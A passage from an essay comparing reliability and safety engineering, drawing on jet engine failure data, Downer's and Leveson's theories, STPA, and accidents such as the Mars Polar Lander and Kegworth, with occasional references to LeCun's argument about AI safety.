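Much of the improvement came from new designs replacing old ones. In 2001–2012, first-generation high-bypass engines, designed in the late 1960s, had 601 uncontained failures per 100 million flights. The second generation, designed in the 1980s using the lessons of the first, had 19, and later generations had 17. The oldest engines were near the end of their lives by then, so age probably explains part of the gap. But their share of high-bypass flights had also fallen from about a third in the 1980s to about 2%, which alone would have lowered the average considerably.

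The older low-bypass engines had no such succession of new designs. Their rate halved from about 119 per 100 million flights in 1982–1991 to 59 in 1992–2000, but then hardly moved. In 2001–2012 there were 12 uncontained failures in about 22 million flights, a rate of 54. (The FAA's own comparison of the three periods gives 13, which does not match its count of events.)

These figures support LeCun's claim about method. Engineers studied failures and changed their designs, and failures became far less common. However, the FAA found no significant progress in reducing events in which crews responded wrongly to an engine fault.

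### Why testing cannot establish extreme reliability

Engineers could not have got these results by testing alone, because failures as rare as the worst ones almost never show up in a test. Suppose an engine fails at a constant but unknown rate of λ failures per hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is

P(no failure in n hours) = e^(−λn)

If the failure rate λ were 3/n per hour, the chance of seeing no failures in n hours would be e^(−3), or about 5%. So after n hours without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n per hour.

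A flawless 150-hour endurance run therefore shows only that the engine fails less than once every 50 hours. To support an ETOPS limit of one shutdown per 100,000 hours, engineers would need 300,000 hours without a shutdown, which a fleet in service can accumulate fairly quickly. But Downer explains that the FAA expects systems whose failure could destroy an aircraft to average more than a billion hours between failures. Demonstrating that would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 342 years with 1,000 engines running continuously. If one engine failed during the test, the requirement would rise to about 4.7 billion hours, or about 540 years.

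Downer cites a lower figure of 114,000 years, the time a single system takes to run for one billion hours. Even that would not be enough for 95% confidence, because a system that failed twice as often as the rules allow would still have about a 14% chance of running that long without a failure.

Past success is also weaker evidence of future reliability than it seems. In 1993, software reliability specialists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini pointed out that if someone knows nothing about a system's failure rate and then sees it run for n hours without failing, the chance that it will run another n hours without failing is only about 50%. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

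Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They found that reliability growth models, which estimate a program's reliability from its record of failures and repairs, still require excessive testing. The same was true of fault-tolerant software, in which several teams write separate versions of a program so that one can compensate for another's failure, on the key assumption that the versions fail independently.

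Engineers similarly assume that hardware units fail independently. If each of two units has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing over some period, the chance that both fail is then 1 in 100 million, and testers only have to demonstrate the 1 in 10,000 figure. But no practical test can confirm independence to the same precision. The record of double engine failures shows that shared causes can matter much more than coincidence.

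Airlines can gather far more evidence than any test programme could. High-bypass engines ran for about 1.23 billion hours between 2001 and 2012. At that rate, the world fleet would take about 29 years to reach three billion hours. Pooling those hours makes sense only if the engines are similar enough that one model's record is evidence about the next.

### Downer's explanation

That similarity is central to Downer's account of why flying is so safe. In *Rational Accidents* (2024), he argues that the usual picture of jetliner reliability hides the practices that produce it, and that those practices are harder to transfer to other technologies than people believe. His earlier paper describes three of these practices.

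The first is accumulated service experience, which exposes rare problems that tests have missed. The second is "recursive practice", a term he takes from the historian Edward Constant, in which engineers investigate failures and use what they learn to refine the design. For example, two planes of the first jet airliner model, the de Havilland Comet, broke up in flight because stress had cracked the metal at the corners of their windows. Pressure tests had not revealed the problem, and later airliners have rounded windows.

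The third practice is design stability. Aircraft makers change their designs slowly, so lessons from old models still apply to new ones. Electronic flight controls and composite materials promised large savings in weight and fuel, but makers waited to adopt them until air forces had used them for decades. According to Downer, regulators who approve a new airliner in effect look at how its predecessors performed and check that the changes will not make it worse.

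*What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* explains why testing gets harder as reliability rises. To build a system that fails once in 10,000 hours, engineers need to anticipate events that happen about that often. Each further tenfold improvement requires them to foresee rarer combinations of circumstances, until the remaining failures come from things nobody thought to test. The article calls these failures "rational accidents" because the engineers had good reasons for their mistaken beliefs.

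Downer's test case is Concorde, the supersonic airliner that departed from the standard design in its wings, materials, speed and altitude. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights before retiring in 2003. The Boeing 737 made about 232 million over the same period. One Concorde crashed, in Paris in 2000, and Downer concludes that the type was at least ten times less reliable than conventional airliners.

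A single crash is weak evidence for this conclusion. With one accident in 50,000 flights, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one in 9,000 flights to one in two million. Concorde may have been much more dangerous than other airliners, but there is too little data to tell by how much. The example is more useful as an illustration of the 3/n rule. Even if Concorde had never crashed, 50,000 flights would have shown only that its accident rate was below about one in 17,000, a rate far too high for an ordinary airliner.

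Some scholars think Downer's kind of worry about tests is overblown. Constant observes that "most of our stuff works most of the time", and the engineer and historian Walter Vincenti argues that engineers need useful knowledge more than certain knowledge. Downer accepts this for most technology, but replies that a claim of one failure in a billion hours is different, because even a small doubt about the test is larger than the failure rate engineers are trying to establish.

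Rebecca Slayton and Graham Spinardi pose a more awkward challenge to Downer's theory. They found that many aviation engineers regard the move to composites as a radical innovation. If the engineers are right, the industry can sometimes make large changes and stay safe. Downer answers that the engineers' view only shows how cautious they are about what counts as radical. He may be right, but his answer makes the theory hard to test, since any change that turned out well could be called modest afterwards. The engine data do not settle the matter. Third-generation engines were about as good as second-generation ones from early in their service, which could be because they resembled their predecessors or because engineers had become better at analysis.

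Downer's explanation supports part of LeCun's argument by confirming that people made jets reliable by learning from failures, without a general theory of safety. But it also implies that the lessons are specific to a particular design, and that anyone who adopts a fundamentally different one has to start again almost from the beginning.

### The conditions for learning from failure

The process depended on five conditions, and whether AI can meet them is a separate question.

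Making jet engines reliable required many similar engines in use. Rare faults appear only over long periods of operation, and a fault in one engine is a useful warning only if others share the design. Downer contrasts airliners with nuclear reactors, which are so few and so varied that their operating record can never confirm the reliability their designers predict.

The failures also had to be survivable. Of the 283 uncontained failures between 1982 and 1991, 275 were below the severe level. Strong casings and spare engines let engineers learn from a broken part without losing an aircraft. When a crash did kill people, the loss was terrible but limited, and investigators and the rest of the industry could still act on what they learned.

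People had to report failures honestly, including harmless ones. Australian law requires operators to report a wide range of technical problems. According to *ATSB Report Shows Powerplant Problems Rare* (Jackman, 2014), the country's safety bureau received 280 reports of engine-related problems in turbofan aircraft between 2008 and 2012, 98% of them low-risk. Only two were uncontained failures, including one on a Qantas Airbus A380 that was heavily damaged but landed without injuries. The bureau cautioned that a high rate of reports for an aircraft type may mean only that its operators are better at reporting. A company that hides its failures can therefore look safer than one that discloses them. The National Research Council found in 1998 that many organisations still lacked adequate systems for reporting incidents, and that reports often depended on staff who might suffer for making them.

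Designs had to stay stable enough for lessons from earlier designs to apply. This was expensive because manufacturers had to delay or give up innovations that could have given them an advantage over competitors.

Finally, regulators needed the power to compel fixes, and airworthiness directives gave them that power over known faults, even when a repair was costly or an airline had never had the problem itself. Commercial pressure also helped, since a reputation for crashes is ruinous for an aircraft maker. But Downer argues that rules could never cover everything. For example, regulators can demand more scrutiny for a new design than for a light modification, but they cannot define exactly when a modification becomes a new design. In such cases, safety depended on managers who were willing to take the more expensive course when no rule required it.

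## Why Leveson treats safety and reliability as different properties

When one engine of a twin-engine aircraft fails in flight, the passengers are usually safe because the aircraft can fly on the other. Nancy Leveson is more interested in the opposite case, in which every part works and the system still causes a loss. High reliability is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for safety, and Leveson argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that engineers widely and wrongly assume a system will be safe if its parts do not fail.

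### What a reliability figure measures

A part with a constant failure rate λ has a reliability of e^(−λt) over t hours. If it fails on average once every 100,000 hours, its reliability over 100 hours is about 0.999. If a machine needs two such parts and they fail independently, the probability that both work is 0.999 × 0.999, or about 0.998. With 1,000 such parts, the probability that all of them work is about 0.37, which is why makers of complicated machines care so much about the reliability of each part.

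But 0.998 is only the probability that both parts meet their specifications. To work out the probability of a loss, engineers need two more numbers:

P(loss) = R × a + (1 − R) × b

Here R is the probability that every part works, a is the probability of a loss when every part works, and b is the probability of a loss when some part fails. Suppose R is 0.998, a is 0.01 and b is 1. The probability of a loss is then about 1.2%. If engineers make part failures a hundred times rarer, the probability of a loss falls only to about 1.0%, because more reliable parts do not reduce a.

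Leveson uses the term "component interaction accident" for a loss in which every part meets its specification. Such accidents are rare in simple electromechanical machines, and Leveson accepts in *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* that reliability engineering can make these machines safer. This holds for the fan disks of a jet engine, because a broken disk is so often dangerous. Her complaint concerns systems with a lot of software and many people, where designers can no longer foresee all the ways the parts may affect one another.

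When b is small, a system can be safe even though its parts are unreliable. Engineers aim for this when they make a machine fail-safe, so that a breakdown leaves it in a harmless state. People can be unreliable and safe too. An operator who ignores a written procedure is unreliable by definition, but operators have sometimes prevented accidents by ignoring one. Leveson blames the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant, partly on operators following the instructions they had learned in training.

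### The Mars Polar Lander

NASA heard nothing from its Mars Polar Lander after it began its descent on 3 December 1999. Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown, when the software had to shut down the descent engines immediately. The sensors also produced brief false signals when the legs unfolded, still high above the ground. Engineers expected these signals, but nobody had written a requirement for the software to ignore them.

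Leveson and Thomas (2018) add in the *STPA Handbook* that the software was not supposed to be running at that stage. The programmers had started it early to spread out the load on the processor. The software registered the false signals as a landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface. Even an object dropped from rest at that height on Mars would hit the ground at about 60 kilometres an hour.

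The legs and the software both did what their specifications required. If each had a reliability of 0.999, the formula would give a 99.8% chance that both would work, but a loss was still very likely. According to Spaceflight Now, when engineers tested a similar lander planned for 2001, the sensors tripped in four out of five leg deployments, and each of those four would have caused a crash.

A test of the whole landing gear before launch should have exposed the problem. But the sensors were wired incorrectly and produced no signals when the legs unfolded, so a fault in one component hid the flaw in the system. Engineers corrected the wiring but did not repeat the test.

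The lander sent no data during its descent, so this account is a reconstruction. According to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, the investigators found compelling evidence that the engine shut down early but could not rule out other causes.

The case is also less damaging to older safety methods than it first appears, because one of them found the hazard. Before the landing, a team of more than 50 senior engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory drew up a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a loss to the events that could cause it. The tree included an early touchdown signal, but the engineers set that possibility aside because the contractor's description of the software and its testing reassured them. Their mistake was to accept a description of the software that turned out to be wrong.

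### The same gun in two places

Leveson gave a simpler illustration in *Safety-III* in January 2026. Someone in an empty desert points a gun away from themselves and pulls the trigger. The gun fires, and nobody is in danger. If the same person does this in a crowded shopping mall, the gun is just as reliable, but the act is unsafe. She concludes that safety depends on context, while reliability does not.

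The second half of that conclusion is too strong, because Leveson's definition of reliability includes the conditions of use, and desert sand might jam the gun. Reliability depends on the conditions that affect whether the gun fires, while safety also depends on who is in front of it. A gunsmith who doesn't know where the gun will be used can make it more reliable but can't make it safe.

The example helps explain why LeCun's remark about turbojets sounds plausible. Airliner engines nearly always work in the same setting, on certified aircraft with trained crews and air traffic control. Because their context varies so little, a more reliable engine usually means a safer flight. But a general-purpose AI could have users in hospitals, banks and children's bedrooms, and its developer may know little about these settings.

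Leveson also writes that most major accidents happen while a system is operating with high reliability. This may be true, but it is weak evidence for her argument. Systems in regular use are reliable most of the time, so most accidents would happen then even if reliability made them less likely.

### When safety and reliability conflict

Making something more reliable can make it less safe. Leveson's example is a nuclear weapon, whose most effective protections against accidental detonation also make it less likely to detonate on command.

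Suppose a weapon detonates when it receives a signal through an electrical channel. The channel has a 0.999 probability of transmitting a real order and, over the weapon's lifetime, a 0.001 probability of producing a false signal. Engineers could add a second, independent channel in two ways.

| Design | Detonates when ordered | Detonates by accident |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.999 | 0.001 |
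| Two channels, both needed | 0.998 | 0.000001 |
| Two channels, either enough | 0.999999 | 0.002 |

Requiring signals from both channels to detonate the weapon makes an accidental detonation a thousand times less likely, but makes the weapon slightly less reliable. If a signal from either channel is enough, the weapon almost never fails to detonate on command, but the risk of an accident doubles. The channels are equally good in both designs, so their quality is not a basis for choosing between the designs.

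Leveson separates a system's mission, which is what it is built to do, from the constraints on how it may do it. A chemical plant's mission is to make chemicals, and one constraint is that it must not poison its neighbours. The plant can meet its production targets for years while leaking toxic waste. In air traffic control, safety is part of the mission, but controllers also have to keep traffic moving, and they could handle more aircraft by letting them fly closer together.

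### Accidents as a loss of control

If reliable parts do not make a system safe, engineers need another account of what does. Leveson's is STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Traditional models treat an accident as a chain of failures, each triggering the next, so engineers try to make the failures rarer or put barriers between them. In STAMP, accidents result from inadequate control over a hazard, and a failed part is only one of many possible reasons for losing control.

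Dulac, Marais and Leveson explain in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011) that the model is made of control loops. A controller, which can be a person, a program or an organisation, directs a controlled process through control actions. It uses feedback about the results to update its process model, which represents the process's current state and how that state can change.

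In the Mars Polar Lander, the software was the controller and the descent was the controlled process. The control actions were firing and stopping the engines, and the leg sensors supplied the feedback. The lander crashed because the software's process model represented it as being on the ground while it was still in the air. LeCun's warehouse robot would make the same kind of mistake if its world model showed an empty aisle where somebody was crouching.

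Control loops also connect the people and organisations around a machine. The legislature controls the regulator, the regulator controls the company, managers control the staff, and an operator controls the machine. Each layer sets limits on the one below through laws, budgets, procedures or direct commands, and needs feedback on whether the limits are working. These layers form the safety control structure. Insurance, professional culture and fear of lawsuits can also count as controls, because control in this sense does not require strict obedience.

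Contaminated drinking water in Walkerton, Ontario, made about 2,400 people ill in 2000 and killed seven. The province had earlier closed a government laboratory that tested water, and private laboratories had taken over the work. The rules did not require them to report bacteria to the responsible ministries. The health minister received no reports of a problem and so believed the town's water was better than it was. Even if the laboratories had tested every sample accurately, the ministries would still not have known about the contamination.

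### How controls erode

The structure that protects people on the first day may not protect them ten years later. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher whose work Leveson builds on, argued in 1997 that organisations under pressure to save time and money drift towards the boundary of safe operation. Nobody knows exactly where this boundary is. A worker who skips a check and sees no harm concludes that the check was unnecessary, and the next worker may skip another.

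Rasmussen analysed the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open. The assistant boatswain normally closed the doors, and the first officer stayed on deck to check. To keep to the schedule, the first officer had returned to the wheelhouse before departure, as was common practice. The ferry was also low at the bow because the crew had to fill its forward ballast tanks to reach a loading ramp built for other ships. The ship's designers, the harbour's managers and the schedulers did not know how their decisions would combine.

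Dulac and colleagues describe a similar drift at NASA before the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003. Budget cuts and pressure to launch reduced the effort put into safety. Accidents rarely follow such cuts immediately, so managers took the lack of an accident as evidence that the cuts were harmless and made more of them.

This kind of erosion can make backup safeguards fail together, much as a flock of birds can stop two engines, because a rushed timetable may weaken all the safeguards in the same week.

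The distinction between safety and reliability also complicates iterative engineering. Leveson agrees with LeCun that engineers learn a lot from failure, and even thinks they learn little from success. But she warns that a good record can make people careless. She also argues that learning from accidents, which she calls "fly-fix-fly", is too slow when products reach the market in two or three years and a single accident can be enormous. Engineers then have to put more effort into preventing the first accident.

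### How STPA works

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the method Leveson and her colleagues developed for finding hazards with STAMP before an accident happens. Engineers can begin before they have a detailed design, when changes are still cheap. It has four steps, shown here with the lander:

1. **Define the purpose of the analysis.** The people with a stake in the system decide which losses they will not accept, such as the loss of the spacecraft. Analysts then identify the hazards, such as a descent too fast for the legs to survive. Inverting a hazard gives a safety constraint: the lander must slow down enough before it reaches the ground.
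2. **Model the control structure.** The analysts draw the controllers, the control actions and the feedback, starting with a simple diagram and adding detail as they go.
3. **Identify unsafe control actions.** For each control action, they ask under what circumstances it would lead to a hazard.
4. **Identify loss scenarios.** They work out why a controller might take an unsafe action, or why a safe one might have no effect.

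*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) describes four ways a control action can be unsafe. The examples here all concern the command to fire the descent engines.

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give a command that safety requires | The engines never fire |
| The controller gives a command that is unsafe in the circumstances | The engines fire after the lander has settled on the ground |
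| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The engines fire too close to the ground to slow the lander |
| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | The engines stop 40 metres above the ground |

In the fourth step, analysts would ask why the software might stop the engines at 40 metres. One possible cause is a false touchdown signal, so they could require the software to ignore signals from the legs until the lander is close to the surface. This scenario is much easier to see after the crash. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, acknowledges that new users may get stuck at this step and proposes a more formal procedure that would also help reviewers find missing scenarios.

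### Perrow and inevitable accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after Three Mile Island. He argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that have both interactive complexity and tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned or can quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, trouble in one part spreads before anyone can stop it. He concluded that people should not build such systems where an accident would be catastrophic.

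Dulac and colleagues think Perrow identified the right dangers but gave up too soon. In their view, he considered only one remedy, redundancy, or adding backup parts, which they agree can make matters worse. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added as a safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But engineers can instead remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen the coupling between parts. Plugs that fit only the right socket prevent wiring mistakes without adding complexity. Shipbuilders can also provide lifeboats without predicting every cause of sinking.

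Perrow's best answer is that organisations choose complex, tightly coupled designs for a reason. Dulac and colleagues concede that such designs often do more and work more efficiently than simpler ones, and they describe how readily NASA managers under pressure cut back on safety. Even if a remedy exists, no one may be willing to maintain it for several decades. Accidents can also be inevitable without being frequent. If an accident would be bad enough, Perrow's conclusion could hold even for a system that has one every few centuries.

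### High-reliability organisations

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers took a more optimistic view. They studied organisations that do dangerous work with few disasters, including American aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They attributed this record to agreement on the importance of safety, training that lets junior staff act in a crisis, constant learning and plenty of redundancy. On a carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing.

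Roberts proposed counting how often an organisation could have failed catastrophically but did not. If the count is in the tens of thousands, the organisation is highly reliable. Dulac and colleagues find this test far too easy. An airline with one crash every 20,000 flights would pass it, yet with 100 flights a day it would have a crash about every 200 days.

Their main objection is that the organisations in these studies had unusually manageable jobs. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft well apart and divide the sky into sectors, so one mistake seldom spreads. The researchers observed aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather. A company that has to meet a deadline with a technology it only partly understands has a much harder job. Leveson adds that organisations devoted to these principles have had some of the worst accidents of the past 30 years,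 and cites the Texas City refinery explosion and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. But two disasters do not show that the principles are harmful, or how faithfully the organisations followed them.

Part of this dispute is about what "reliability" means. For Roberts, an organisation fails when a catastrophe happens, so her "reliability" is close to what Leveson calls safety. La Porte and Roberts could also reply that people have to protect the gaps between aircraft every day from pressure to fit in more flights, and that how they manage it is worth studying. Dulac and colleagues themselves recommend that other organisations copy much of the carriers' safety culture.

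### Hollnagel's Safety-II

The Danish safety researcher Erik Hollnagel thinks safety specialists pay too much attention to accidents. In the approach he calls Safety-II, safety means that as many things as possible go right, and investigators should study how people adapt their work so that it usually succeeds.

Leveson objects that "things go right" is too vague to guide anyone. It could describe hospital patients enjoying their meals, or a chemical plant filling its daily quota while polluting a river. She also thinks people learn little from success. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, treated patients hundreds of times before a design flaw led to a massive overdose. She says people can adapt only if the system's designers have given them timely information and a way to intervene. At Fukushima in 2011, the operators were highly trained, but the tsunami flooded electrical equipment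 in the basement and left them without working instruments or controls.

Hollnagel's best answer could use one of Leveson's own examples. A nurse did not give a patient a drug before an operation, and the patient was harmed. The nurse had never given the drug before similar operations, without any trouble. This operation was a new type that required it, but nobody had told her, and everyone assumed somebody else was responsible. The same thing happened three times before investigators used Leveson's approach to find out why. To explain the omission, they had to understand how the staff normally worked, which is what Hollnagel recommends. Someone who had studied that routine when the hospital introduced the new operation might have noticed the gap before anyone was hurt.

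### Whether a better specification would be enough

Defenders of reliability engineering can argue that safety is reliability measured against a complete specification, and that Leveson's argument depends on her choosing narrow ones. On this view, the lander's software met its requirements only because they were incomplete. If they had included "ignore signals from the legs until the lander is near the ground", the same behaviour would have counted as a failure. Likewise, if a chemical plant's specification forbids toxic leaks, a leaking plant is unreliable.

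This is correct by definition, since a system is safe if it always meets a specification that covers the whole system and rules out every unacceptable loss. But engineers could no longer establish the system's reliability by multiplying figures for its parts, because some of the requirements would concern how the parts work together. They would also have to include the behaviour of operators, managers and regulators. Above all, somebody would have to find out what belongs in the specification, which is the purpose of hazard analysis.

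So the objection changes what Leveson's distinction is about but doesn't remove it. Reliability engineers ask how often a system departs from its specification, and safety engineers also ask whether the specification is good enough. The same question applies to LeCun's guardrails, which also cover only the harms that somebody thought to forbid.

### Labour, probabilities and evidence

A more practical complaint is that STPA takes a lot of work. Analysts must check each control action in four ways and in many contexts, and every unsafe one may have several causes. Leveson and Thomas claim, though, that STPA takes far fewer resources than the older methods. STPA also has no natural stopping point, since analysts can never be sure they have thought of every scenario.

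STPA also produces no probabilities, which Leveson regards as a strength because probabilities for software and human decisions are often little better than guesses. Even hardware estimates can be badly wrong. The maker of a lithium-ion aircraft battery calculated that a cell would vent about once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks.

People with limited time and money have to decide what to fix first. The FAA could see that broken engine disks deserved more urgent attention than broken blades because it knew how often each caused serious harm. STPA links every scenario to a loss, so analysts can rank scenarios by severity but not by likelihood. Some users have tried to fill this gap. Berger's *STPA Guide*, published in Finland in 2023, for example, offers optional extensions to the method and covers the risk priority number, a score engineers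 traditionally use to rank failures. Analysts can use STPA to find scenarios and reliability data to help rank those that involve hardware.

Leveson and Thomas report that in every published comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many others, often involving software or parts that had not failed. In some trials the analysts did not know that the system had already had an accident, and only STPA identified the cause. Finding the cause of a real accident is better evidence than a longer list of scenarios, which may include many that would never happen.

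Leveson describes two early applications of STPA. In one, MIT and the Japanese space agency compared it with fault trees on an unmanned cargo spacecraft. They sorted the causes into those that both methods found and those that only STPA found, and had no category for causes that only the fault trees found. In the other, analysts looked for ways an American missile defence system might launch by accident, and found so many that testing and deployment stopped for six months. In many of the scenarios, every component was working as intended.

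MIT lists a 2024 evaluation in which specialists from the FAA, its European and Brazilian counterparts, the UN's civil aviation agency and NASA tried STPA on real systems. They compared it with current practice and recent accidents, and reported both benefits and limitations. A 2023 blind study compared STPA with HAZOP, which chemical engineers use to examine how a process might deviate from its design.

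John Thomas, who helped develop STPA, co-wrote both studies, and Leveson reported the earlier results. People who know a method well will probably get more out of it than an ordinary engineering team would, though that does not make the findings wrong. The comparisons also mostly measure how many hazards analysts find. The engineers who studied the Mars Polar Lander found the right hazard and dismissed it, so finding more hazards does not guarantee fewer accidents. Leveson's evidence that a systems approach prevents accidents comes mainly from aviation, which had become very safe before anyone used STPA.

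## What aviation accidents show about reliable engines

In the 1990s, the aircraft industry identified a group of accidents that began with an engine fault and had not become rarer as engines improved. This suggests that reliable engines are not enough to make flying safe.

### The crew-response study

On 13 December 1994, a small turboprop airliner (a propeller aircraft with jet-type engines) crashed at Raleigh-Durham in North Carolina, killing 15 of the 20 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that the pilot had wrongly assumed an engine had failed and then mishandled the aircraft. He had apparently misread a light showing that a recovery function had switched on.

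In 1996, the FAA asked the Aerospace Industries Association (AIA), the American manufacturers' trade body, to develop guidelines for an engine-failure indicator. The AIA wanted to study past accidents before settling on a solution. The AIA and its European counterpart, AECMA, assembled a group of regulators, accident investigators, pilots' associations, airlines and manufacturers. Their report was *Propulsion System Malfunction Plus Inappropriate Crew Response* (1998).

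The group looked for events in which one engine malfunctioned, the aircraft could still fly safely, and the crew responded wrongly. Each manufacturer supplied records for its own products. For large Western-built turbofan aircraft, the group found 79 such events between 1959 and 1996, including 34 accidents.

| What happened in the turbofan events | Events | Accidents | Fatal accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
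| The crew rejected the take-off | 30 | 16 | 1 |
| The crew lost control | 14 | 12 | 7 |
| The crew shut down or throttled back a working engine | 27 | 2 | 1 |
| Other | 8 | 4 | 2 |

Pilots rejected nearly all of these take-offs at or above V1, the speed beyond which a crew should continue because the aircraft may no longer be able to stop on the runway. Rejecting them a few seconds earlier would have been sensible. The group concluded that in every resulting accident, the aircraft would have flown satisfactorily if the crew had continued.

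The usual trigger was a compressor surge, in which the airflow inside the engine breaks down and reverses. At high power it can sound like a shotgun fired ten feet away. Many simulators left out the noise and vibration, and pilots mostly practised a simple loss of thrust at V1. The group found no adequate training material on recognising modern engine faults, and no rule that required pilots to learn how to recognise them.

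Worldwide, about three of these accidents happened each year in normal service and about two in training. Turbofans accounted for about one accident a year in each category. Engines had become much more reliable over the previous 20 years, but the accident rate per departure had stayed roughly constant. The evidence for turboprops was thinner because few of the aircraft had flight data recorders and few of the crews had survived. The group kept 75 of the 114 turboprop events it had collected and saw no trend in the yearly numbers since 1985.

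The group inferred that crews had become more likely to respond wrongly. The reasoning is simple:

accidents per flight = malfunctions per flight × accidents per malfunction

If malfunctions become ten times rarer and the accident rate does not change, each malfunction must have become ten times as likely to end in an accident. One possible reason is that pilots get less practice handling malfunctions when engines are reliable. The group estimated that a pilot would experience, on average, only 0.7 to 0.9 serious engine malfunctions in a career. If these occur at random, 41% to 50% of pilots will never have one.

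But a more detailed analysis in the same study, of engines made by General Electric and its joint venture with Snecma, found that the number of take-offs crews rejected above V1 had risen in line with departures, while the chance of this mistake per alarming malfunction had stayed constant. These results imply that alarming malfunctions during take-off had not become rarer per departure. The rate of in-flight shutdowns, the usual measure of reliability, may therefore be a poor guide to how often these malfunctions occur.

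The numbers are also small. Ten accidents in a decade could reflect a true average of about 5 to 18 per decade, so a moderate improvement could easily go unnoticed. The study is good evidence that better engines had not eliminated these accidents, but only suggestive evidence that reliability had made pilots worse at handling faults.

Some precautions against engine failure had become dangerous. Between 1959 and 1998, turbofan crews had 30 accidents while practising for engine failure in real aircraft, almost as many as the 34 in normal service. The group recommended practising in simulators instead. It also examined turboprops with autofeather, a device that turns a failed engine's propeller blades edge-on to the airflow to reduce drag. The device was fitted and armed in at least 15 of 26 cases in which the crew lost control during take-off.

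The FAA originally asked about an indicator, but the group found no clear evidence that better indicators would reduce mistakes. It mainly recommended realistic simulators and compulsory training in recognising faults, with checks on whether the training worked.

### Operational factors in mature fleets

More than 20 years later, manufacturers and regulators from the United States, Canada and Europe reviewed the engine-related events of 2001 to 2012 that the FAA's third report had graded severe or worse. Their review, the FAA's *Continued Airworthiness Assessment Methodology* (2021), concludes that the risk in mature fleets came mainly from operational factors. Crews mishandled faults or misused working engines, and some operators neglected basic maintenance.

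The review lists 22 of these events for high-bypass turbofans. In ten, more than one engine lost power, for reasons that included fuel leaks, ice, birds and sand. The reviewers classed another eight as crew errors or wrong responses to a malfunction. Only two began with an uncontained failure.

In 2002, both engines of an airliner in Asia stopped in heavy rain and hail. The weather radar's display had saturated, so the most violent part of the storm looked like a clear patch and the crew flew into it. They tried to restart the engines, but poor maintenance had left the battery too weak. The aircraft came down in a river, and one person died. In Leveson's terms, the pilots' process model was wrong because their feedback was wrong. Radar makers have since changed the software.

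Operational factors account for much of the remaining risk partly because engineers removed so many mechanical causes. Newer engines powered most of the high-bypass fleet but had relatively few of the severe events, which the reviewers credit to better design and manufacturing and to how airlines used them. As engines age, they tend to pass to operators with less money and experience, so it is hard to separate the effects of old design from those of poor management. The reviewers found no accidents caused by basic maintenance shortfalls among airlines under the strictest US rules.

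The review also contains some of the best evidence that training can reduce accidents. It uses one manufacturer's records from 1973 to 2018 to calculate how often crews rejected a take-off above V1 after a startling engine symptom. The rate fell from a peak of about one in five in the mid-1980s to about one in 500 in the decade after 2000. Because the rate counts mistakes per symptom, a drop in the number of symptoms from better engines cannot alone explain the fall.

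The FAA and industry had issued a take-off training aid in 1994 and an awareness package in about 2000. The timing is consistent with the training having helped, although nobody ran a controlled trial and other measures may have contributed. After 2010, the figure rose to about one in 100. The reviewers think this happened because trained pilots retired and their replacements had never seen the package. They recommended renewing the package and making it permanent, along with better maintenance training, bird control and sharing of technical lessons. The earlier improvement involved only one kind of mistake, and the FAA's broader comparison had found no significant progress in reducing wrong crew responses overall.

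### Kegworth, 1989

On 8 January 1989, a fan blade broke in the left engine of a British Midland Boeing 737-400 flying from London to Belfast. The engine surged, the aircraft shook and smoke entered the cabin. The pilots shut down the right engine, which was working normally.

When the pilots throttled back the right engine, they also disconnected the autothrottle, which let the damaged left engine settle at a lower power. The shaking and smoke eased, which seemed to confirm their diagnosis that the right engine was at fault. The left engine failed when they needed more thrust on the approach to East Midlands Airport. The aircraft hit a motorway embankment near Kegworth, and 47 of the 126 people on board died.

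The captain had attributed the smoke to the right engine because of what he knew about the air conditioning on earlier aircraft. The left engine's vibration gauge showed the real problem, but many pilots had learned to ignore such gauges because they were unreliable on older models. The new gauge was more reliable, but it was small, and the airline's training had not stressed the improvement. The pilots had taken a short conversion course without a simulator that had the new instruments.

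Several passengers and cabin crew saw flames coming from the left engine, then heard the captain announce that he had shut down the right one. Nobody told him about the discrepancy. The missing safety controls were adequate conversion training and a dependable way to get information from the cabin to the cockpit.

A stronger blade would also have prevented the accident. Investigators found that the blade had broken from a kind of vibration that occurred at altitude and that certification tests on the ground had not revealed. The manufacturer modified the engine, and the way crews used it was also corrected, so Kegworth supports iterative engineering as well as Leveson's view.

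### Jeju Air Flight 2216, 2024

On 29 December 2024, birds struck a Jeju Air Boeing 737-800 as it approached Muan International Airport in South Korea. The pilots broke off the approach and then landed with the wheels up. The aircraft slid off the runway and hit a concrete structure supporting a localiser, an antenna array that guides landing aircraft. Of the 181 people on board, 179 died.

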